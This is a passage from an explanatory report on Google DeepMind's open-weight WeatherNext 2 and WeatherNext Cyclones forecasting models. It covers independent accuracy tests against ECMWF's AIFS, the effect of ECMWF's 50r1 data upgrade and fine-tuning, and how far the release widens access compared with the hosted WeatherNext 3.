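Software developers produced two early uses of the open weights, kashif's PyTorch conversion and the public demonstration that runs WeatherNext 2 next to ECMWF's AIFS. Both show that outsiders can run the models, though a demonstration is much less demanding than a forecasting service that has to deliver every six hours. Open-Meteo's WeatherNext 2 forecasts use Google's hosted data, not the open weights.

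Google DeepMind hopes for much wider use, and its *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) mentions local forecasters, renewable energy and preparation for extreme weather. DeepMind's Ferran Alet told Hunt (2026), in an interview for *Ask a Scientist*, that access lets academics "freely experiment with the models". Alet also said that weather agencies want to extend their public cyclone forecasts from five days to seven, and a 15-day model could help.

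#### Independent tests

The best independent evidence for WeatherNext Cyclones is still the National Hurricane Center's review of the 2025 season. Outside users should expect similar strengths, especially in track forecasts, if they use the same starting data and tracker.

Google also cites a newer independent test by Brightband, which scores AI and conventional models as their forecasts come in. According to Google, Brightband ranked WeatherNext 3 as the most accurate global weather model. Because the test covers WeatherNext 3 rather than the August weights, it provides little evidence of their accuracy.

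The most relevant recent test of WeatherNext 2 is Google's own, in which Rasp and colleagues compared live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 2 was about level with ECMWF's AIFS ensemble on temperature and slightly better on wind at 10 metres, but AIFS did better on rainfall. It therefore makes sense for users who mainly need rainfall forecasts to test AIFS as well before committing to WeatherNext 2.

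That comparison covers only six weeks, and the live model may differ from the published one. The paper gives the live model's cut-off year as 2024 in one place and 2025 in another, while the published WeatherNext 2 networks have a 2024 cut-off.

#### A change in the starting data

People who run the weights also have to allow for a change in their starting data. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the weather model behind its analyses to version 50r1. The published networks were trained on analyses made with earlier versions, so their starting data now differ slightly from their training data. Because AIFS had trained on some of the new data, WeatherNext 2's results against it suggest that the upgrade did not seriously reduce WeatherNext 2's accuracy, but they do not show how much accuracy it lost.

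Google trained WeatherNext 3 on data from the new version, 50r1, including experimental data from as early as 20 January. Users of the open weights can fine-tune their own copy on 50r1 analyses. By early December 2026, ECMWF had produced more than 800 of these at six-hour intervals, enough for a first attempt at fine-tuning. Users can keep the last few weeks out of training and use them for testing. People who use Google's WeatherNext 2 forecasts have to either wait for Google to fine-tune that model or switch to WeatherNext 3.

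### How far the release widens access

The argument that the release widens access is strongest for cyclone forecasting. A weather agency can now run the model that the National Hurricane Center used in 2025, adapt it to local waters and keep using it without Google's approval. Agencies in Japan and other countries that cannot use Google's recent forecast data can do this too. WeatherNext 3 is only slightly better at predicting track and intensity, so these agencies lose little by using the older model.

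They can also produce a 1,000-member ensemble themselves, which previously only Google could provide, for about $70 in computing. Google's live service is still easier to use and probably faster.

The argument that Google kept the most valuable part is stronger for everyday weather. Outsiders cannot run or adapt WeatherNext 3, which starts a new forecast every hour, predicts temperature at 5 km resolution and produces the best rainfall forecasts. Google trained the live version on data up to 30 June, so WeatherNext 3 must have been well advanced when Google released the older weights on 6 August. Google now recommends WeatherNext 3 "for all new projects", which leads most new users to the hosted data.

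An agency with few technical staff may still find the hosted data more useful than the open weights, because it can receive WeatherNext 3 forecasts without running a model. It could also keep a working copy of WeatherNext Cyclones, and test it before each storm season, in case Google changes or withdraws the service.
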